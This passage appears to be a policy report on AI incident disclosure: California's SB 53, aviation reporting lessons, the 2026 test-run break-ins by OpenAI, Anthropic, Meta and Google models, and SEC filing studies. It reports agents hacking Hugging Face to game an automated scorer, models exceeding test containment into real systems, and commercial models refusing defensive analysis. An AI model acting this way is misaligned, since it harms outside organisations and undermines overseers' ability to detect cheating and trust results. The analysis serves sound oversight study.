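None of this was law by late November 2026. Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

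### What a yearly total can tell a reader

California's first summary is due before any new definition can take effect. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, gives the date as 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, though at a minimum this could be little more than a count of them. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

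Readers learn less about each developer from incident reports that omit names. Suppose five developers, like those in the earlier example, each have a one-in-five chance of being careless and report every incident. If two named developers file reports, then by Bayes' rule the chance of carelessness is 0.43 for each of those two and 0.11 for each of the other three. If the reader knows only that two of the five filed reports, the chance for every developer is 0.24, the average across all five.

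The anonymous total has barely changed the reader's opinion, which started at 0.20, and has made the three developers without incidents look slightly worse. On average over all possible totals, the squared gap between the reader's estimate and the truth falls from 0.160 to 0.156, while with names it would fall to 0.140. The total therefore provides a fifth of the improvement that names would, and would provide only a tenth if there were ten developers.

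A total is more useful for judging the industry as a whole, but only if readers know what share of incidents developers report. If there are 30 incidents a year, and developers report 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second, the total triples from three to nine even though AI has become no more dangerous. Similarly, if California adopts the wider definition, the first total under the new rules will probably be much higher than the last under the old rules, and readers will learn almost nothing about safety by comparing them.

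A total of zero for 2026 would be the easiest to misread, because under the current definition a year with dozens of escapes and no injuries could produce no reportable incidents. Readers who know that OpenAI had more than 80 losses of control would attribute the zero to the narrow definition, but others might take it as proof that the industry was safe and end up worse informed than if the state had published nothing.

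Anonymity also protects some developers more than others. Only a few companies train models above the threshold, and readers could easily match a description of a well-known breach to newspaper stories about it. The developer's name would stay hidden mainly when the public had never heard of the incident, which is when people would learn the most from knowing the name.

### The case for confidentiality

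The first argument for keeping reports confidential is that developers who expect publicity or a lawsuit will write as little as possible and, in doubtful cases, decide that an incident does not need to be reported. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot request them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

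Security is a stronger argument for keeping some reports confidential. A useful report on how a model escaped explains which weakness the model exploited, and other companies may have the same weakness. Publishing the explanation before they fix the weakness would help attackers. The report may also contain trade secrets.

These reasons support delaying or editing a report more than keeping it secret permanently. Describing a weakness does much less harm once companies have fixed it. California's confidentiality rules also keep the information from people who could use it for defence. The state may share reports with the governor, legislators, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers that have the same weakness. LawAI proposes alerting those developers confidentially and publishing anonymised findings.

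### What aviation learned

Aviation has half a century of experience with confidential reports. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The programme has since received more than two million reports.

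Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Danish air traffic controllers used to report few mistakes because they feared punishment and publicity. A 2001 law made their reports confidential, protected controllers from penalties for what they reported, and made it an offence not to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

A sudden decline in the controllers' work cannot plausibly explain such a large increase. But Denmark introduced confidentiality at the same time as protection from penalties and a penalty for failing to report, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much confidentiality contributed. The figures also count reports rather than accidents. More reports give an authority more to learn from, but they make flying safer only if someone acts on them.

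Removing names hides a pilot's identity better than it would an AI company's, because there are many thousands of pilots. Pilots also risk their own lives if a danger persists, while a company that reports an incident may be protecting a product worth billions. Protection from penalties could let the company escape responsibility for careless testing. LawAI suggests a milder form of protection for the EU, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions.

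NASA also publishes many of the confidential aviation reports, without names, in a public, searchable database, and warns that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is. The programme's protection does not cover accidents. A separate agency investigates those and publishes its findings, including the airline's name. A similar arrangement for AI would keep near misses confidential but make public an account of any incident in which a model attacked an outside organisation. Neither California nor the EU requires such an account to be published.

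### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a developer for failing to report an incident. The closest case is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows the state to sue over violations of other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53.

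Much of the dispute is about how much information OpenAI gave the attorney general. He says that the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on either account.

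Officials can use subpoenas to get far more than the four items in an SB 53 report, but they first have to know that something has happened. Incident reports are supposed to give them that warning. In this case, OpenAI's public announcement in July would have been enough to start an investigation, and there is no public evidence that the state received an incident report before then.

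## The AI security incidents disclosed in 2026 and the reactions to them

Between July and September 2026, victims, journalists and the developers revealed that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. There is no public evidence that a legal duty prompted any of the announcements. OpenAI's report to the EU's AI Office on the Hugging Face breach was confidential.

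### Who revealed each incident

| Date | What the public learned | Who revealed it | From incident to discovery | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | The victim | A few days at most | A few days |
| 21 July | The attack came from OpenAI's agents | The developer | About a week | 1 day |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations | The developer | About three months for the earliest | 6 days |
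| 5 August | A Meta model had broken into another company's systems | The press | Unknown | Probably a week or two |
| 26 August | Details of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI and two research organisations | Already public | 37 days after OpenAI found that its agents were responsible |
| 18 September | A Google model had broken into three companies' systems | The press | Two to three months | About seven weeks |
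| 24 September | An OpenAI agent had gained access to files on an Australian government health portal | The victim | 54 days | 44 days |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to publish anything. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was running it. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

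OpenAI took longer to realise that it was responsible. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role only that week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

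OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, while California's lawsuit alleges that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Both accounts may be partly right, because the notice had been public for three days when the tool raised its alert and may have made OpenAI's staff take the alert more seriously.

Anthropic gave the most complete first account. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The company had managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

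Meta said much less than Anthropic. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann, The Information) broke the story, citing unnamed sources, one of whom said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described the company's statement as brief and vague. Because Meta has not said how many test runs it conducted, outsiders cannot compare its record with Anthropic's.

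Google took the longest to tell the public about its incidents after learning of them. The testing company Irregular alerted Google at the end of July, but Google disclosed the incidents only when the Wall Street Journal asked, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). By then it had informed the three victims and federal authorities, as Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports. Willison (2026) presumes that the Wall Street Journal had received a tip.

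Google said it stayed silent because its model had done no harm. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems. But companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look, and these three had not invited Google. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, told the Journal that the real problem was models carrying out actual cyberattacks outside their limits. In his view, the public has reason to know about such incidents even when nobody suffers, because the next one may cause more damage.

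OpenAI found the breach of an Australian portal for Medicare statistics on 11 August but did not notify the agency that runs it until 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent that month checking the facts. The government then took another two weeks to tell the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

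On 16 September, during those two weeks, OpenAI published its framework for voluntary reporting, with six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaving agents. ITPro counts the Medicare breach separately from those six, so anyone who took them for a complete list was mistaken. OpenAI may have been leaving it to the Australian government to announce the breach.

A rule requiring publication within three days of discovery would have made Google publish more than six weeks earlier, but Anthropic only three days earlier. It would not have revealed either company's incidents before late July, because neither company knew about them before then. Faster publication would have helped most where developers already had the facts, and better monitoring would have helped wherever they were slow to notice an incident.

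### How the account of the first attack changed

A quick disclosure may also be wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies wanted more detail. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was still trying to understand what had happened.

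On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis. They concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages took part.

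This is more worrying than the July account because an agent that tries to fool the scorer is undermining its developer's ability to detect cheating, not just cheating on one test by looking up the answers. Someone who formed an opinion in July and paid no attention in August would have underestimated the problem.

The August reports had limits too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, although the events that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. But the outside researchers corrected OpenAI on an important point, which suggests that it had not restricted them to material that supported its first account.

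### Whether one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted its review, and the timing makes this easy to believe. The review began on 23 July, two days after the announcement. Anthropic found worrying records that day and had identified all three incidents by the next, although the first had gone unnoticed since April. It evidently could have found them months earlier but had no reason to look.

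The link to Meta and Google is probably Irregular. Anthropic's three incidents happened in tests involving the company, which Anthropic formally notified on 27 July. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular's statement that it notified all the relevant developers in late July and that Google's incidents had the same cause as those at other companies. Irregular may have told Meta and Google because of what Anthropic found, or it may have started checking its own records when OpenAI made its announcement. Either way, it is hard to explain why so many old incidents surfaced within a few days unless the Hugging Face attack prompted the search.

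The same is probably true of the Medicare breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI had been examining its models' wider activity since the Hugging Face attack, so that attack very likely prompted this review too.

Disclosures did much less to persuade other companies to publish. Only Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its findings within days of making them. Meta and Google both knew by the end of July that Anthropic or OpenAI had made similar incidents public, but the press reported Meta's and Google's incidents before either company did. Meta might have been preparing an announcement when The Information published its story, while Google had decided not to make one.

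Google's silence is a good example of why the unravelling argument fails for incidents, since outsiders could not tell whether Google was hiding one or had none. Suppose that in August an observer put the chance that Google had had a similar incident at 80%, and expected a developer with an incident to reveal it three times out of four. By Bayes' rule, the chance after Google's silence would be

P(incident | silence) = (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.5

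Even this suspicious observer would have thought it equally likely that Google had nothing to report. Google faced no apparent penalty for staying silent, so it had little to gain by speaking.

The shared contractor also affects how much outsiders should learn from the number of companies involved. If one mistake in setting up the tests led to all three developers' models breaking into real systems, the three cases are closer to a single sign that the industry tests its models carelessly than to three independent ones. Sabin reports, citing one source, that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the developers share responsibility for the mistake, but a developer that had never used Irregular would not necessarily have the same problem.

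The models' behaviour after they reached real systems is more informative, because it varied. Anthropic's oldest model in the review, Opus 4.7, carried on after it recognised that its target was real, while its newest stopped. Google says its Gemini model stopped in all three cases. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

### What officials did

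Political reactions in Washington can sometimes be traced easily to a specific disclosure. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's statement on 5 August. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cited Reuters in a letter calling for federal standards on testing and containment, and for mandatory disclosure of incidents during tests. The news clearly prompted the letter, but the letter does not show that the senator had changed her mind about AI.

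The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed members of Congress in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. CNA describes two federal proposals under discussion by September. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The other would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Neither had become law, and a House recess until November left little chance of quick action.

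The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also opened an inquiry into AI companies. It could act against a developer that had concealed known dangers or exaggerated its safeguards. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosures may not have prompted it. The later incidents could have given the FTC more to investigate, though there is no public evidence that they changed its plans.

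The White House settled for a voluntary accord with AI companies. California went further. Its governor issued an order in September to widen incident reporting, and its attorney general sued OpenAI in November. Both were responding to the cyberattacks, although California had been regulating frontier developers since 2025 and might eventually have tightened its rules without the attacks.

The AI Office in Brussels sent its first formal requests for information three days after the August reports. The timing could be a coincidence, since the office's enforcement powers were less than a month old.

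Google's case suggests that publicity can prompt a response even when informing officials does not. Federal authorities heard about Google's incidents before the public did and took no visible action, whereas a senator sent a letter within two days of Meta's incident becoming public. The comparison is imperfect because an agency may investigate privately, while a senator has reasons to respond publicly. The authorities may also have had little time to act, since it is unclear when Google informed them.

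Australia's government knew about the Medicare breach for two weeks before it told the public. Documents tabled in parliament in November show that OpenAI sent its email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public, and that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

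The email stated that an OpenAI model had used the weakness to read internal files, but it arrived where Services Australia expected routine reports, and staff processed it as one. A telephone call to a minister with the same facts would probably have got a faster response. Information Age adds that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so the possibility of an announcement was already affecting their plans.

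When Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public, much of his anger was about how OpenAI had handled it. He complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken too long and had only written to a public mailbox. His government set up a taskforce to examine AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. It also wanted to know why its own systems had missed the breach.

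Australia reacted more strongly than the known damage would suggest, since the agent had reached no personal records as far as anyone knew. Albanese's government now plans an AI safety law in 2027. Information Age says the breach added to the case for this law, which implies that the government was already considering one.

Hugging Face, by contrast, was conciliatory. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had acted without malice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had admitted responsibility within a day of finding the evidence and was helping with the investigation. This prompt disclosure may have earned goodwill, but the reactions could also differ because Hugging Face's business involves working with AI developers, while Albanese had to answer to voters.

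### What developers told people to conclude

Each developer published its interpretation along with the facts. OpenAI presented the Hugging Face attack partly as evidence of how capable its models had become. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was publishing early findings to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of". In the same statement, OpenAI included a chart from the UK AI Security Institute on how well models sustain long cyber operations, and invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

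Anthropic said its incidents were mainly an operational failure. Its models had used basic techniques, and for most of each run they had treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that it had found its own before the victims noticed. Google emphasised that its model had stopped and said the model had behaved appropriately.

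Each of the three interpretations flattered the company that offered it, though it may still be true. They lead to different expectations. If OpenAI's attack shows great capability, customers might pay more for its models and governments might fear them more. If it shows poor control, customers should worry about the developer's competence, even if the model is no better than rival models.

Outside experts disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the security specialist Jake Williams called the attack a control failure because a model that could do what OpenAI described had not been properly contained. This criticism is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since compromising a large company this way required a badly secured test and probably also a strong model. The attack is evidence of both capability and carelessness, and how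 much each contributed depends on technical details that most investors and voters cannot judge.

### Whether investors saw capability or danger

Investors might have welcomed the Hugging Face attack if they believed a more capable model would earn more. They might also have expected lawsuits, stricter rules and slower work. OpenAI said its new controls would slow its research. No study appears to have measured which expectation was stronger, and the available prices are not well suited to measuring this.

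OpenAI had the most informative incident, but it is private and has no public share price. If investors reward capability, they should have reacted most favourably to OpenAI's attack, which involved much more sophisticated hacking than the others. Anthropic is also private. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed, but their incidents followed a mistake in setting up tests and revealed little about what their models could do. Both companies also earn most of their money from advertising, so even a large change in beliefs about their AI would barely move their share prices.

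Timing also makes the share price reactions hard to interpret. News of Google's confirmation spread on a Friday evening in New York, so most investors couldn't trade on it until Monday, after a weekend of other news. Large American technology companies were also reporting their quarterly results in late July and early August, so a change in a developer's share price in those weeks could be a response to its spending plans or sales.

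Pooling all seven dates in the table would help only a little. Under the assumptions MacKinlay used to calculate the power of event studies, a researcher would then detect a true effect of 1% about one time in four. That also assumes each date brought independent news, but several followed up the same story.

Even the first notice contained more than one piece of news. Hugging Face reported that leading commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and advised other companies to have such a model ready. An investor could have traded shares on 16 July because of that advice, regardless of who was behind the attack.

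For OpenAI and Anthropic, the nearest substitutes for a share price are reports of their funding, revenue and plans to list on a stock exchange. A developer's valuation can rise after an incident even if the incident worried investors. Suppose its revenue grows by 80% between two funding rounds, and safety concerns lead investors to pay 15% less for each dollar of revenue. The valuation still rises by 53%, since 1.8 × 0.85 = 1.53. An outsider who saw only the two valuations might conclude that investors had ignored the incident or even liked it.

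New models create the same difficulty. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol a week before Hugging Face's notice. Investors who became more optimistic about OpenAI that month could have been responding to Sol, news of the attack or sales figures. To separate these causes, a researcher would need something like a record of what investors asked for during negotiations. Requests for new safety conditions would be evidence of concern, which a headline valuation can't provide.

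### What the public thought

Americans were clearly uneasy about AI after the disclosures, but it is much harder to show that the disclosures caused their unease. In March, months before the first notice, 55% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University already said that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Vesti.bg's *AI не успява да спечели доверието на хората*. That was well above the previous year's figure.

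The best before-and-after figure comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question first appeared in March.

An increase of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the August sample was about the same size as the other, the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points. A pollster would need about 4,000 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point change. The August survey was also too late to serve as a baseline, since Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their accounts in July.

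Other polls measured opinion only after most of the disclosures.

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
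| Quinnipiac | 30 September | 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

The Quinnipiac results come from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and the AP-NORC result comes from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

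These numbers cannot be combined into a trend because the questions differ. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because she fears for her job, without ever having heard of Hugging Face. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The 2026 incidents mostly concerned the threat from AI itself, so they may have influenced public opinion less than their prominence suggests.

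Warnings from inside the industry also grew louder in September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and a researcher at his company resigned over the danger to humanity. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were asking for slower development and more oversight. Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll that month in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. He attributed people's fear to what AI leaders had been telling them and did not blame any particular incident.

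Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the series of breaches prompted Amodei's call. If so, the disclosures could have influenced many people who never read them, by changing what a prominent executive was willing to say in public. A poll could test this by asking the same people, before and after an announcement, how likely they think a developer is to lose control of a model, and then asking where they heard about the announcement.

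## AI incidents in US securities filings

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said nothing publicly about their models' break-ins until the press found out. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies have shares that trade on American exchanges, so they must describe their most important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Anyone can read these filings, and a company that misleads investors in them may face fines and lawsuits. Listed companies often warn that AI could cause harm, but they almost never tell investors about a particular incident.

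### What companies have to tell investors

An American company files an annual report on Form 10-K, shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K when certain major events happen in between. Foreign companies use similar forms. Warnings about AI belong in the annual report's Risk Factors section, which the quarterly reports can update.

A company has to disclose a risk if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the shares. The materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of the loss. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 10% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit over its chatbot. The expected loss is $10 million, or 0.002% of the company's value, so investors could reasonably ignore it. The same lawsuit could cost a company worth $200 million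 half its value, and that company would almost certainly have to warn its shareholders.

In securities filings, companies need to report harm to other people only if it might also hurt the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes how changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. This threatened the outlets' revenue and press freedom in Turkey, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterwards. In the same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet had already warned investors about.

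Defenders of this standard argue that serious harm to others eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company, and that investors will hear about it then. Critics want double materiality, under which companies would also disclose harm that never costs them money.

### How often companies had warned of the risk

To see which AI harms companies tell investors about, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. A human coder's labels closely matched the models' labels on samples of both incidents and warnings.

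The study excluded most incidents because no company involved files with the SEC. OpenAI, for example, which does not file, was involved in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from both before and after the event.

| When the company's filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
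| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure rates varied widely with who was harmed. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or is attacked, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. Privacy violations and discrimination fell in between. People whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue, but no particular person can claim compensation for the damage disinformation does to public debate.

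This fits the idea that companies disclose what may cost them money, but it does not prove it. The researchers could see the companies' warnings but not their costs, so some companies may have left out harms to society that were expensive for them.

Chance does not explain the gap. When the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year, companies appeared to have warned in advance of 29% of harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data. But the size of the gap depends on the number of risk categories. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share of harms to society falls from 98% to 58%, because a warning about a chatbot's mistakes then counts as a warning about damage to public information. The undisclosed share of system failures stays at 33%.

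Disclosure also depends on company size. Tesla had warned in advance of the relevant risk for 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so for only 8 of its 150 (5%). A series of crashes could threaten Tesla's main product, whereas the cost of an injury in an automated warehouse is tiny compared with Amazon's revenue. Under the materiality standard, the largest companies can therefore omit harms that a smaller company would have to disclose.

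The share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell because incidents with a matching warning rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while the number without one barely changed, at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter.

Companies rarely added these warnings because of their own incidents. The researchers counted 972 cases in which a company first disclosed a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, during the first full season of annual reports after ChatGPT's release. The companies' lawyers seem to have responded more to general alarm about AI than to incidents at their own companies.

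### Why these figures overstate disclosure

A match in this study means only that the company had mentioned the right type of risk. For example, Microsoft told investors in January 2023 that "AI algorithms may be flawed". This counted as a warning about its Bing chatbot, which made things up in long conversations, even though investors could not have learned anything about Bing from that sentence.

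Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 incidents for which the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. In 89 of them, a warning described the kind of harm that occurred. But by one coder's count, only 46 of the warnings were about the same kind of AI system or use, and most of the others were about the company's AI in general. If the study had required warnings to match the system or use, the share of incidents with a warning both before and after would have fallen from 44.5% to about 22%. The researchers were also lenient with incidents that involved several companies, accepting a warning from any one of them.

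Companies rarely changed a warning to reflect an incident. They left the text unchanged after 45% of the 845 incidents, and after another 44% they edited it without adding anything about that type of risk. Meta warned in January 2026 about attacks on its AI tools. That April, hackers tricked its AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. In its next filing, Meta edited the warning but added no new information about such attacks. Companies themselves reported only 33 of all 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

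Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, asked whether investors could find a particular incident in a company's filings. They took 307 incidents involving 21 American companies from one of the same databases and searched the forms each company filed over the following 12 months.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
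| Only a related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or the same harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The two studies got different results on general warnings mostly because they used different definitions. One found nothing relevant for half of its incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla found nothing relevant for only 7%, but they counted a passage if it mentioned either the technology or the harm. Only 84 of their 278 incidents had a passage that mentioned both. The two studies found similar rates of actual incident reports, at 1.7% and 1.3%.

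The few incidents that companies disclosed to investors had usually led to large losses or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

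Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, which is too few to tell whether the severity of the harm affected disclosure. Even if companies were three times as likely to disclose severe incidents, a study of this size would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time.

Someone who read only the filings would have missed nearly all the incidents in the public databases. The missing reports are not evidence that companies broke the law, because most of the incidents may have been immaterial. Some companies may also have told investors on earnings calls or in press releases, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search.

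### When everyone gives the same warning

General warnings about AI have become routine. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched the annual reports of about 7,000 companies a year and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of the companies listed AI among their risks without mentioning it in their business descriptions. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, the share naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

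A warning tells investors less as more companies give it. Suppose that one large company in five is seriously exposed to AI risk. At first, 28% of the exposed companies and 8% of the others include a warning, which makes 12% overall. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a company with a warning is exposed is

P(exposed | warning) = (0.2 × 0.28) / (0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.08) = 0.056 / 0.12 ≈ 0.47

Two years later, 72% of each group includes the warning. A company with a warning then has a 0.20 chance of being exposed, the same as a company picked at random. There are six times as many warnings, but investors cannot use them to tell which companies are more likely to be exposed.

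Real warnings are probably a little more informative than this, but companies have reasons to copy one another. *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, a law firm's article by Lee, describes the drafting of risk factors as inherently defensive and often influenced by what similar companies write. Including an unnecessary warning does a company almost no harm, but leaving one out may help shareholders who sue. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but that this link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed.

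A general warning can also mislead. If a company writes that its AI "may" harm users when it already has, readers may conclude that nothing has happened yet. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by presenting actual misuse of user data as only a possibility. But private investors cannot sue for a pure omission under the main US rule against securities fraud, although the SEC can still act. A company that has had an incident may therefore be legally safer saying nothing than writing a vague sentence about it.

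A warning can be useful when it includes past incidents as well as predictions. In February 2021, Tesla told investors that accidents involving its cars had already killed or injured people and that it expected more.

The risks closest to the break-ins of 2026 are among those that companies mention least. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge no AI risk.

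### Share prices after AI incidents

*Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that share prices reacted less to an incident when the company had disclosed the AI risk beforehand, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. This is what we would expect if warnings inform investors, because the incident would then surprise them less.

The warning may not be the cause. Suppose an incident would reduce a company's value from 100 to 95. If investors think it has a 10% chance of happening, the shares trade at 99.5 and fall by 4.5% when it does. If a warning persuades them that the chance is 20%, the shares trade at 99 and fall by 4.0%. The warning shifts a little of the loss earlier but doesn't change the total. To halve the later fall, it would have to convince investors that an incident was more likely than not, and a sentence that most large companies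 include is unlikely to do that.

Company size could produce a much larger difference, because the same loss barely moves the share price of a very large company. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, account for 87% of the incidents with a matching disclosure. A comparison that ignores size could therefore find smaller share-price falls among companies that had disclosed the risk, even if no investor had read the warnings. The types of incident also differ, since companies warn mainly about system failures.

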